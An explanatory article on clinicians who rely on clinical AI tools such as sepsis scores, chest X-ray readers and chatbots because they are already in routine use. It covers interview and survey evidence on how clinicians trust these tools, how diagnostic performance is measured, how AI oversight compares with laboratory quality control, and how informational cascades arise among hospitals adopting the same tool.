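# Clinicians' reliance on AI in routine use and the assumption that it was properly developed and tested

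## What does it mean to rely on clinical AI because it is already in use?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns learned from data to help care for patients. It marks suspicious areas on scans, estimates risks, drafts notes and answers medical questions. Many doctors and nurses who work with it did not choose it and cannot test it.

For example, a doctor on a hospital ward opens a patient's electronic record and sees, next to the temperature and blood pressure, a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient looks only slightly unwell, but the score is high, so the doctor orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics an hour or two sooner than she otherwise would have. She does not know who built the score, which patients they tested it on, or when, but it was already in the record when she started the job, and her colleagues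 act on it. If she thinks about it at all, she assumes the hospital would not display a score that nobody had checked.

She is making an inference from use, supposing that the tool was properly developed and tested because it is in routine use (in ordinary patient care, outside a study or pilot). She may be right, and the score may be excellent. But its presence in the record shows only that somebody, perhaps years ago, decided to switch it on. How much she can learn about the score's quality from that decision depends on what that person checked beforehand.

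### The tools, and how common they are

There are four main kinds of AI in routine clinical use. Image-reading software marks possible abnormalities on an X-ray or scan, or moves urgent images up the radiologist's queue. Risk scores in the electronic record use vital signs, laboratory results and history to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a fall or a return to hospital. Ambient documentation software, often called an AI scribe, records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note. Clinical chatbots answer typed questions in prose, usually with references. Scribes and chatbots are generative AI, which composes new text, while risk scores are predictive AI. The difference matters because clinicians can compare a drafted note with their memory of the visit, but have much less to compare a risk score with.

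The most recent national figures for American hospitals come from the American Hospital Association's survey of information technology. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals for 2025. About 81% used some form of AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI. Hospitals used it to draft notes (73%), to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness (70%) and to help interpret images (55%). One person answered for each hospital, so the figures measure whether a tool is used anywhere in the hospital, not how many clinicians use it or how often.

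Richwine and colleagues call the 77% more than double the previous year's rate, which somewhat overstates the growth. The 2024 figure, 31.5%, comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, in which Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) counted only generative AI built into the electronic record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double the 2024 rate.

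In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February 2026, 72% of those who answered the question named at least one use of AI in their own practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", but its report gives 81% as the share with "any awareness or use". That figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%); 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

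OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, has spread quickly. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (Harvard Medical School, 2026) describes a *JAMA* study of its use by American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors but did not fund the work, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* The press often reports that 65% of American doctors use the chatbot, but *OpenEvidence* (Exame, 2026) notes that this figure is the company's own claim and not an independent measurement.

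Figures from elsewhere are less complete. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, a survey of surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 61.9% of respondents used the free version of ChatGPT and only 12.7% used no chatbot. Their most common purpose was scientific writing, so the survey is weak evidence of how they use chatbots when treating patients.

Clinicians usually get a risk score because their hospital installed it, but a chatbot can spread by word of mouth. Harvard physician Anupam Jena told NBC News that "everyone is using" OpenEvidence, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire that draws on *Financial Times* reporting, says that NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, formally integrated the tool after clinicians had already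 started using it. The hospital may well have examined the tool closely before integrating it. But a new doctor who finds it among the hospital's approved systems cannot tell whether the hospital did so or approved it mainly because clinicians were already using it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as relying on others in the expectation that they will act competently and in good faith. Software cannot act in good faith, so a clinician's trust in it is confidence that it will give consistent and reliable results. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that confidence. Clinicians may trust a tool that lacks these properties or distrust one that has them.

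A clinician relies on a tool when she acts on its output, and over-relies when she acts on output that is wrong. Because reliance is a behaviour, it does not require trust. A nurse who distrusts a sepsis score may still respond to every alert because the hospital's protocol requires it.

Much of the trust in clinical AI is surrogate trust, which a user takes over from a person or body that endorses the tool. Sagona and colleagues point out that clinicians have to trust both the tool and the institution that chose to deploy it. This trust is only as well founded as the endorser's knowledge of the tool. The endorser may know a great deal about it, or may be relying on a vendor or a nearby hospital.

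Relying on clinical AI because it is already in use can be reasonable. Sagona and colleagues compare AI with the MRI scanner, which patients don't understand but trust doctors to use, and with acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose exact mechanism remains unclear. They argue that AI may also earn trust through a record of getting things right, without a full explanation of how it works. That seems right but incomplete. They attribute trust in acetaminophen to clinical trials and regulatory oversight as well as to decades of use. Acetaminophen also stays the same across hospitals and years, whereas a risk model may perform differently in another hospital and can be changed overnight by its maker.

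People sometimes cite a tool's popularity in place of the missing evidence. When critics questioned OpenEvidence's answers, its founder, Daniel Nadler, replied that there was no contest over which tool doctors use and trust, according to Avvenire. Doctors' trust in the tool does not show that its answers are trustworthy, which is what the critics had questioned.

When asked, physicians sensibly give more weight to validation than to other physicians' use of a tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said it was important to adoption that a trusted entity had validated a tool's safety and efficacy and monitored it over time, while 44% said the same of other physicians using it. But the survey asked about adopting a tool, and a doctor who finds a score already on the screen never has to make that decision.

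### How to measure a tool's performance

Saying that a tool "works" can mean several different things, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and the software flags a patient whenever the score passes a set threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
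| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms even though the sensitivity and specificity sound respectable.

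Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 without it. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but sets off more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.90 would rank 42,750 of them correctly. A model with a high AUROC can still have a low positive predictive value,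 because the AUROC does not measure how many flags a ward will see.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, a property known as calibration. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have sepsis. Halving every patient's score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a patient whose real risk is 20% would then be given a risk of 10%, and a doctor who trusts that figure may decide to wait.

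### The five links in the inference

In the doctor's own terms, the inference from use runs as follows:

1. Someone tested the tool.
2. The test was sound.
3. It covered patients like mine and the use I make of it.
4. The result still holds.
5. Someone would have told me if it did not.

Her conclusion depends on all five links, and any one can fail even if the others hold. Modest doubts also add up. If she is 90% sure that someone tested the tool, and 90% sure of each later link assuming the earlier ones hold, she should be about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power).

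The developer, the regulator and the hospital may each have left testing to another. It is easy to assume that one of them tested the tool because any of them could have. Hospitals also alter what they buy. In the 2025 survey, 51% of the hospitals using AI reported tools they had developed themselves, and Richwine and colleagues think these are mostly modified commercial products, for instance with new prompts (the standing instructions given to a generative model). A developer's test of the original does not cover the altered version. Testing can also be very limited. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covers just 11 studies of a product with some 700,000 monthly users, and all 11 were limited in scope or confined to niche fields.

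Whether a model is sound is a separate question. Developers who test a model on the same patients they used to build it will overestimate its performance. External validation avoids this by testing the model on patients from other places or times. A subtler flaw is relying on inputs that are recorded only after doctors suspect the condition. For example, a sepsis score that uses antibiotic orders as an input will rise in patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Its AUROC will look good even though the score gives those doctors no new information.

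Even a sound test may not show how a tool will perform on a particular ward. The fall from 30% to 7% in the example happened only because sepsis was rarer, and real hospitals differ in many more ways. A hospital can check directly by validating the tool on its own patients and data. The tool also needs to have been tested for its intended use. Testing a score as a prompt for nurses to take another look does not show that it is a sound reason to withhold antibiotics. This mismatch is clear with chatbots, which evaluators have tested largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, as Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their own evaluation used 620 questions that physicians had actually asked. Unlike questions in a specialty exam, real questions may fall outside the physician's own field. TechTarget reported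 that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics.

A model's performance can drift over time as the mix of patients changes, the laboratory replaces an analyser, or doctors change their practice in response to the model. Sometimes the product changes too. OpenEvidence's makers update it continuously, which, according to the systematic review, limits what an evaluation at a single point in time can show. A favourable study may describe a version that is no longer available to clinicians.

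The doctor's last assumption, that someone would have told her, holds only if somebody is monitoring the tool and can reach her. Everson and colleagues found that among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 65.6% had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 53.3% monitored most or all of them after deployment. At least 12% therefore did the first without the second. Even if a hospital does monitor a tool, a warning about it is of little use to a physician who, like 9% of those in the American Medical Association's survey, is unsure which AI tools the practice offers. The doctor cannot tell from the lack of a warning whether the hospital reviews a score every month or has not looked at it since installation.

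## Do clinicians assume that AI in use has been properly tested?

Some clinicians have told researchers that they assume the AI they use has been properly tested. It is unclear how common this assumption is, because researchers have mostly asked what would make clinicians trust AI, and seldom what they believe about the testing of a tool they already use. The most direct evidence comes from a clinic in Singapore that introduced an AI program for chest X-rays in January 2025.

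### A chest X-ray program in Singapore

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors at a public primary care clinic who had used Lunit INSIGHT CXR at least once. The program classifies X-rays as normal or abnormal and marks suspicious areas on a heat map. If it classified an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act at once instead of waiting for the radiologist's report, which arrived by the next day. Abnormal X-rays went to the front of the radiologists' queue.

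Many of the doctors assumed that somebody had rigorously validated the program and that regulators had reviewed it. Kuang and colleagues don't say how many, as is common in interview research. Some doctors had clear ideas of what the checking should involve. One wanted an independent body outside the organisation to have tested the program, and wanted it continually audited. Another expected the ministry and professional bodies to have reviewed it.

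Use of the program was mandatory, and many of them took this as a sign of its legitimacy as well as an instruction to follow. One said that it "seems more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it", and trusted the institution to have added safeguards. These doctors were judging the program by somebody else's decision to deploy it, which is very close to the inference from use. A colleague was less comfortable with this, saying that in their culture people do what their superiors tell them without asking why. He wanted the institution to explain the program's purpose instead of announcing that it would probably become mainstream care.

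Colleagues also influenced doctors' willingness to use the program. One doctor spoke of a "herd effect" and said she might not use it if many others did not. Another said he would find it more credible, and want to use it more, if the rest of the team found it useful. Success stories also circulated. One doctor had heard that the program picked up a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and that the patient then received care. Such a story is good evidence that the program caught one collapsed lung, but it doesn't show how many the program missed, and people are less likely to tell stories about misses.

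One doctor thought that a widely used tool "recognized as of high standard" could also help doctors defend their decisions legally, whereas a process still under trial could not. Whether or not a court would agree, this belief gives doctors a reason other than accuracy to prefer popular tools.

Another doctor rejected this reasoning. She said that being "widely used or accepted doesn't necessarily mean that it's correct", and that she would be the one who had to call the patient back and change the plan if it was wrong.

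The doctors' assumption was largely true in this clinic. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority had approved the program, and the institution had reviewed it, validated it locally and chosen the alarm threshold after conducting its own study. The doctors had also attended briefings, so they had more to go on than the program being in use. One remembered that its sensitivity was quite high, which reassured her when it classed a film as normal, though sensitivity alone does not show how reliable a normal result is. The hope for continual auditing had less support, because Kuang and colleagues mention auditing as something that could address doctors' concerns but do not describe a standing audit at the clinic.

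The study has other limits. The program was a pilot, so this was not quite routine use, and a radiologist still read every film. The doctors relied heavily on that arrangement. One called it "a safety net for all of us", and another thought that without it, family doctors would unfairly bear all the responsibility. Their trust in the program was therefore partly trust in the radiologists, and they might have been much warier of a program working alone. They were also speaking to a fellow physician at their own workplace. Several of the researchers worked at the clinic, and the one who oversaw the program's introduction sat in on two sessions before withdrawing in case his presence discouraged criticism. Kuang and colleagues suggest that confidence in institutions may be unusually strong in the local health system, though they did not set out to test this.

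### Trust borrowed from colleagues and institutions

Clinicians in another study reasoned similarly about tools they had not yet used. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 people, including 20 clinicians, about software that infers a patient's behaviour or mental state from phones and wearable sensors. One clinician said that, in addition to the empirical evidence, it would help if "people that I trust and respect were using it".

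Rai and colleagues describe surrogate trust, in which clinicians assume that a tool has been adequately appraised because a person or institution they trust has confidence in it. They consider this a rational shortcut for clinicians who lack the time or expertise to evaluate a tool themselves, but warn that it can mislead clinicians if nobody has validated the tool properly.

Eight of the 20 clinicians mentioned agreement with trusted sources as a reason for trust, and seven mentioned accuracy, consistency and validation. These counts suggest that clinicians give endorsement and evidence roughly equal weight, but fewer than eight may have had endorsement in mind, because "trusted sources" included established diagnostic criteria as well as respected colleagues. Seventeen of the 20 were also researchers or developers, and probably thought more about validation than most of their colleagues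 do.

Radiologists with experience of AI gave a similar mixture of reasons. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. Sixteen said that their trust in a tool was influenced by the institution that developed it, and they generally preferred universities and other non-commercial developers to private companies. Ten said that colleagues' opinions influenced their trust, and 11 wanted evidence such as large clinical trials or peer-reviewed publications. Radiologists also trusted a tool more if reputable hospitals had adopted it, major radiological societies had endorsed it, or it had European certification. Chupetlovska and colleagues do not say how many mentioned adoption by other hospitals.

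These radiologists still cared about performance as well as reputation. Seventeen of the 18 named accuracy and reliability, and most of those ranked them highest. Two said that a reputable institution might persuade them to try a tool, but that they would adopt it only if it proved accurate and reliable. That policy is sensible for a radiologist who can choose whether to keep a tool, but less useful to a ward doctor who starts a job where a score is already in use and cannot easily check its results.

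Primary care doctors may be especially inclined to trust an AI tool that specialists endorse. A Singapore doctor explained that radiologists had taught her and her colleagues to read X-rays, so the radiologists' approval would make the program more credible. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, lists dermatologists' recommendation among the factors that affected Swedish primary care clinicians' trust in a melanoma detection tool. Specialists' endorsement deserves more weight than popularity among non-specialists if the specialists have compared the tool's output with their own findings.

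Some clinicians leave it entirely to others to judge whether an AI tool has been properly tested. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital said it was verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". People interviewed for a report by Health Education England, an NHS training body, similarly thought that most healthcare workers do not know enough to ask meaningful questions about how an AI model was designed. The nurse's trust is reasonable if her hospital does verify its tools, but she can find out only by asking the hospital.

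Inexperience may strengthen this tendency. The Health Education England interviewees warned that junior and non-specialist clinicians may accept AI advice uncritically when deciding about unfamiliar conditions. In Jordan, an emergency doctor in his second year of practice said that a prompt to consider a diagnosis he might have missed was reassuring, "like having a silent supervisor". Senior clinicians in the same study were more inclined to withhold trust until a tool had proved reliable. If this pattern is general, AI advice most reassures the clinicians who are least able to notice when it is wrong. But the evidence for the pattern is a handful of interviews and expert opinion, and none of these researchers measured how often junior doctors followed bad advice.

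### Trust without any belief about testing

Clinicians can also trust a tool without having a view on whether anyone tested it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies, one of which concerned a sepsis tool already in use at a 285-bed American hospital. The 13 physicians and seven nurses interviewed there were generally willing to trust the tool although they did not fully understand it, and there was confusion about how it differed from conventional decision support. Of the studies here, this is the closest to the example of the doctor with the sepsis score, but it does not show that the clinicians assumed the tool had been properly tested. They may have trusted it because it had seemed right about patients they knew.

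Clinicians often trust a program because it agrees with their own judgement. The Singapore doctors grew more confident when the program's output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. Six of the 20 clinicians whom Rai and colleagues interviewed mentioned a tool's fit with existing beliefs and experience as a reason to trust it. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study of 14 radiologists at a German hospital with a stroke program. Some of them used the program more when it confirmed their findings.

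This does test the tool to some extent. A radiologist's report gives an independent answer to compare with the program's, but a doctor's own impression is a much weaker standard. If she and the program both miss a faint nodule, their agreement looks like a success, and if the program finds a nodule she missed, she may count it as a false alarm. Rai and colleagues warn that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, can lead clinicians to overvalue tools that agree with them. Doctors may therefore place a lot of trust in a tool that mostly repeats their own opinions and adds very little.

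Even with a reliable standard, one doctor's experience accumulates slowly. A participant in Singapore estimated that he dealt with about two chest X-rays a day. Suppose that one film in ten shows disease and that the program misses one diseased film in ten. He would encounter one miss in every 100 films, or about one every ten working weeks, and would recognise it only if he saw the radiologist's report. He could easily use the program for a month or two without seeing a miss and conclude that it never misses disease.

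Familiarity with AI can make clinicians' trust in it either more justified or less justified. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, clinicians became less sceptical as they gained experience with AI tools and saw quality control and evidence of performance. But participants also said that clinicians occasionally accept AI output without verifying it.

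A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour may be that the AI is useful. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) give examples from their own work as visualisation researchers, some of whom build medical AI. One of their groups adopted a program for outlining cells in images without checking its validation, because it did what they needed reasonably well. Several organisations were eager to use another model that the group had built, months before the group had finished validating it. The group also saw clinicians unconditionally trust predictions from a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient, in cases where the group knew that some of the predictions were wrong.

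These are anecdotes from an opinion piece, without counts or an explanation of how the researchers judged the clinicians' trust. They are useful mainly because they describe what people did with a tool, which interviews about attitudes cannot capture. They also suggest that clinicians may never ask whether a tool was tested. A clinician who has never thought about testing will act much like one who wrongly assumes it was done, but will have no assumption to report to an interviewer. Interviews could therefore underestimate how often clinicians use tools without good grounds for trusting them.

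### Clinicians who ask for proof

Many clinicians say they would not take a tool on trust. In one study, a senior cardiologist in Jordan wanted proof that AI "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". Others in the study gave reasons why testing elsewhere might not be enough. An infectious disease specialist pointed out that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so a model trained on American prescribing data could recommend the wrong drugs. A pharmacist said patients often take herbal treatments without mentioning them, so a program that includes no question about them cannot detect a dangerous interaction. Seventeen of the 22 participants worried about AI giving wrong answers with apparent certainty.

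These are good reasons not to assume that a test covered patients like one's own. However, many participants were thinking about AI they expected to use in future. It is easier to demand proof that a tool works locally before the hospital installs it than after colleagues have come to rely on it, when asking for proof holds up their work.

Clinicians in an American survey were similarly cautious. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. Only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights, while 79% agreed that over-reliance on it puts patients at risk. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

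The 47% is easy to over-interpret because the median answer was neutral. The spread of answers implies that no more than about a quarter of respondents disagreed, so more were undecided than distrustful. Thirty-five of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Among the 22 who had, 17 were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations. That group is small, and people who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it.

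The question also concerned AI in general. A doctor can doubt that AI is reliable and still trust the particular score on her hospital's screen, because she assumes the hospital chose a good tool. A low opinion of AI in general could even make the hospital's choice seem more important. The Emory survey did not ask whether respondents thought their own hospital had tested its tools.

Clinicians say they want evidence. All 57 Emory respondents rated transparency as important or very important. Darla and colleagues also showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and seven preferred a version with a fuller explanation and a link to the supporting study. In a much larger survey by the American Medical Association, physicians gave more weight to validation by a trusted entity than to use by other physicians.

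This can be consistent with the Singapore findings. Physicians who want a trusted entity to validate AI want someone else to test it, which is sensible because few of them could do so themselves. But they still have to find out whether the testing took place. A doctor may infer that a tool has been tested from its use on the ward precisely because she values validation. One Singapore doctor said that the program had to meet the same standards as any other medical investigation, and asked about its sensitivity, its specificity and the gold standard used for comparison. Yet many in the same group assumed that validation had already taken place.

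### From stated attitudes to behaviour

There is too little evidence to say how common the assumption is. Only the Singapore researchers report it directly, and they studied one program in one clinic. Kuo and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, which included 689 people in interviews and 402 in focus groups, but many of those studies are less relevant because their questions were about hypothetical AI. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (2022), a study of AI for diagnosing rare diseases, noted how little empirical research there was on the views of developers and clinical users.

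Researchers also mean different things by trust. Only 15 of the 40 studies in the review by Mertz and colleagues defined the word explicitly, and no two used the same definition. The counts of eight of 20 clinicians who mentioned trusted sources and 16 of 18 radiologists who mentioned institutions therefore do not show that radiologists are more easily influenced. The interviewers asked different questions about different tools. They also counted the people who raised a theme, and someone who did not mention colleagues' opinions may still follow them.

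Researchers could measure the assumption directly with a survey. They could ask a hospital's clinicians whether a specific tool already in use there had been tested on local patients, then compare the answers with the hospital's records. This would show how many clinicians wrongly believe a tool was tested and how many don't know about testing that was done.

It would take an experiment to find out whether the belief changes what clinicians do. Researchers could give clinicians identical cases with identical AI advice, some of it wrong, and randomly vary only the description of the tool. One group would read that 500 hospitals use it, another that a regulator has approved it, and a third that their own hospital has tested it on its patients. A comparison group would read no description. If the clinicians who read about the 500 hospitals followed more of the wrong advice than the comparison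 group, the tool's popularity would have caused over-reliance. If they followed as much wrong advice as those who read about local testing, they would be giving popularity the same weight as a test.

Such an experiment may exist, but none of the studies discussed here is one. Darla and colleagues varied the wording of their mock alerts, and eight of the 11 clinicians preferred an alert that did not mention AI. But the two alerts in each pair differed in several ways, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and the researchers asked which version clinicians liked, not which one they would follow.

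## When is widespread use good evidence that a tool is safe?

A doctor who trusts a sepsis score because her hospital uses it is treating it like the rest of her equipment. She prescribes potassium based on a blood result without checking the analyser, and orders a CT scan without asking when the scanner was last serviced. She doesn't have time to test everything herself. The strongest argument for inferring that a tool is safe from its widespread use is that medicine already relies on this inference, and it is usually right.

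With blood tests, it works because other people do a great deal of checking that the doctor never sees.

### Why doctors can trust a blood result

US regulations (eCFR, *Title 42*) require a laboratory to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and precision before it reports any patient's result from a new test system. This applies even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has already cleared the system. On each day that staff measure patients' potassium, they also run two control samples with different known concentrations. If the controls fall outside the set limits, the laboratory may not report patients' results.

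An approved outside organisation also tests the laboratory about three times a year, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a guide from the federal agency that oversees laboratories. The organisation sends samples, which staff must analyse exactly as they would a patient's, and then grades the answers. In tests for the family of bacteria that includes the cause of tuberculosis, for example, a score below 80% is a fail under federal regulations (eCFR).

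A laboratory that fails a round of testing must find the cause and look back for patients whose results may have been wrong, which is a kind of recall of results. If it keeps failing, CMS can make it stop offering the test until it passes two rounds in a row.

Mammography has similar safeguards. According to a federal notice on govinfo, each facility needs a yearly survey by a medical physicist, a yearly inspection, and accreditation, which includes a review of its mammograms of real patients. FDA's *Annual MQSA Inspection* says that the inspector watches a technologist image a phantom, a test object that stands in for a breast. If a quality measurement falls outside its permitted range, the facility must take corrective action, according to the definitions in eCFR.

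These systems have gaps. The mammography law does not cover other scanners, and laboratories that do only low-risk tests are exempt from proficiency testing. Laboratory staff also know which samples are part of the proficiency test. But someone regularly measures the error rate, and someone can stop the testing if the rate is too high. Doctors who trust a blood result benefit from these checks even if they don't know about them.

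### How much of this exists for AI

Radiology has partly built the same safeguards for AI through ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). According to ACR's *Site Attestation Information*, recognised centres have a documented process for local experts to assess a model on local data before its long-term use, and they periodically re-evaluate whether it is serving its purpose. The scheme relies on centres attesting to their own practice, which is a weaker check than having an outsider send samples and mark the answers.

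The college also has a registry, Assess-AI, that monitors the performance of AI in use and compares it with national peers. An article from AHRA, an association of imaging managers, recommends both schemes and notes that many organisations find gaps in their testing and monitoring only after a tool goes live. The college's council is expected to approve formal accreditation in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*.

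There is less oversight elsewhere in the hospital than in the laboratory, according to a comparison in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* by the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a society of laboratory professionals. ADLM describes responsibility for AI as scattered among IT departments, research groups, clinical departments and vendors, and says that many organisations lack the infrastructure for continuous monitoring. It recommends creating external quality assessment for AI, as it had already requested in a 2025 letter, with proficiency testing as the model.

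The association wants laboratory professionals to have a central role in overseeing AI, so it has an interest in this comparison. But *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, also found that monitoring was not well developed. One informaticist wanted the equivalent of a car service manual, with a check of the model's data and performance every three months, and expected this to come "in the future".

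A manufacturer can recall AI software that counts as a medical device, but a doctor cannot learn from the recall which of her past decisions the faulty software influenced. To find the affected patients, the hospital would need a record of what the software displayed, when, and to whom.

Some of the gap exists because AI scores are harder to check than lab tests. A control sample has a known potassium level, but a hospital has no correct answer to compare with a single patient's 20% risk of sepsis. It can judge the score only over many patients, once it knows which of them had sepsis. That makes routine quality control for AI slower and more expensive than running two samples each morning.

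Without these safeguards, the doctor must rely on the fact that other hospitals use the tool. Whether their use is evidence that the tool is safe depends on how they came to use it.

### How hospitals can all follow one another

People who copy each other for good reasons can all make the same mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to copy what she has seen others do, whatever her own information suggests.

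Their simplest model is easy to apply to hospitals. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each hospital runs a private test that is right 75% of the time. It can also see what earlier hospitals decided, but not their test results.

Hospital A follows its own test and adopts the tool, so Hospital B can infer that A's test was favourable. B adopts if its own test is favourable too, but if it is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin. If B adopts, Hospital C sees two adoptions and should adopt even if its own test was unfavourable, because A's result cancels C's and B's adoption is still evidence in the tool's favour. Hospital D knows that C would have adopted whatever its own test showed, so D learns nothing from C's decision. D is therefore in the same position as C, and so is every hospital after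 it.

Cascades start quickly. Even if the tests are barely better than guessing, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten decisions is below 0.1%. Cascades are also often wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if tests are right 75% of the time, there is an 81% chance that the group has settled on the correct choice by the thousandth decision. A thousand hospitals therefore do only slightly better than a single hospital relying on its own test, which would be right 75% of the time, although pooling all their test results would almost certainly give the correct answer.

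A well-informed leader can make this worse. If the hospital with the best test decides first, the next hospital defers to it and all the later ones follow, so the whole group relies on one test. The radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich trusted a tool more if reputable hospitals had adopted it. This makes some sense, since a reputable hospital may well test more carefully, but they should count its judgement only once, however many hospitals follow it.

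To prevent copying, CMS, which regulates laboratories, forbids them to discuss their proficiency test results with each other before the deadline or to send the samples to another laboratory. A laboratory that sends samples elsewhere can lose its certificate. Without these rules, ten laboratories might agree only because nine had copied the tenth's result.

In the model, cascades are also easy to break because they reflect so little information. One public result, even one slightly less reliable than a single hospital's test, can be enough to make the next hospital consult its own test again. If an average of one result of ordinary reliability became public per thousand decisions, the chance of settling on the correct choice would rise from 81% to 86%. With ten per thousand, it would be 98%. A few published evaluations could therefore improve hospitals' choices more than hundreds of further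 adoptions would.

Hospitals may be slower to change course than this suggests. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish cascades from conformity caused by penalties or by the advantages of doing what everyone else does. Such conformity tends to grow stronger as more people join in. A hospital that has paid for a tool, trained its nurses and written the score into a protocol has reasons to keep the tool that are unrelated to its accuracy.

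Medicine may be prone to cascades. In *The Economics of Iatroepidemics and Quakeries*, Bikhchandani, Chandra and colleagues (2001) modelled physicians who learn from their colleagues' treatment choices and so imitate them. Such imitation could explain why practice varies so much from place to place, and some treatments that doctors later abandoned may have spread this way. But the model is theoretical and does not show that hospitals choose AI in cascades. Hospitals also talk to each other, and one that shares its test results as well as its decision gives the others much more evidence.

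### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a tool is adequate for its intended use, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that a hospital that tests a tool before deciding adopts an adequate one 90% of the time and an inadequate one 30% of the time. Because the hospital is three times as likely to adopt an adequate tool as an inadequate one, its decision to adopt triples the odds to 4.5. That is a probability of 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or about 82%.

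| What the doctor learns | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Chance the tool is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| One hospital tested it and adopted it | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| One tested and adopted it, and nine copied that hospital | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Ten tested it independently and all adopted it | 59,049 | about 88,600 | over 99.99% |
| Ten have it because the vendor switched it on by default | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
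| Two tested and adopted it, and one tested and rejected it | 1.3 | 1.9 | 66% |

Ten hospitals use the tool in three of these cases, but the chance that it is adequate is 60%, 82% or almost 100%, depending on the case. The nine hospitals that copied the first add no evidence that the tool is adequate, because they would have copied it whether or not it was. Use that results from a vendor's default setting also adds no evidence, because default settings put good and bad tools into hospitals equally often.

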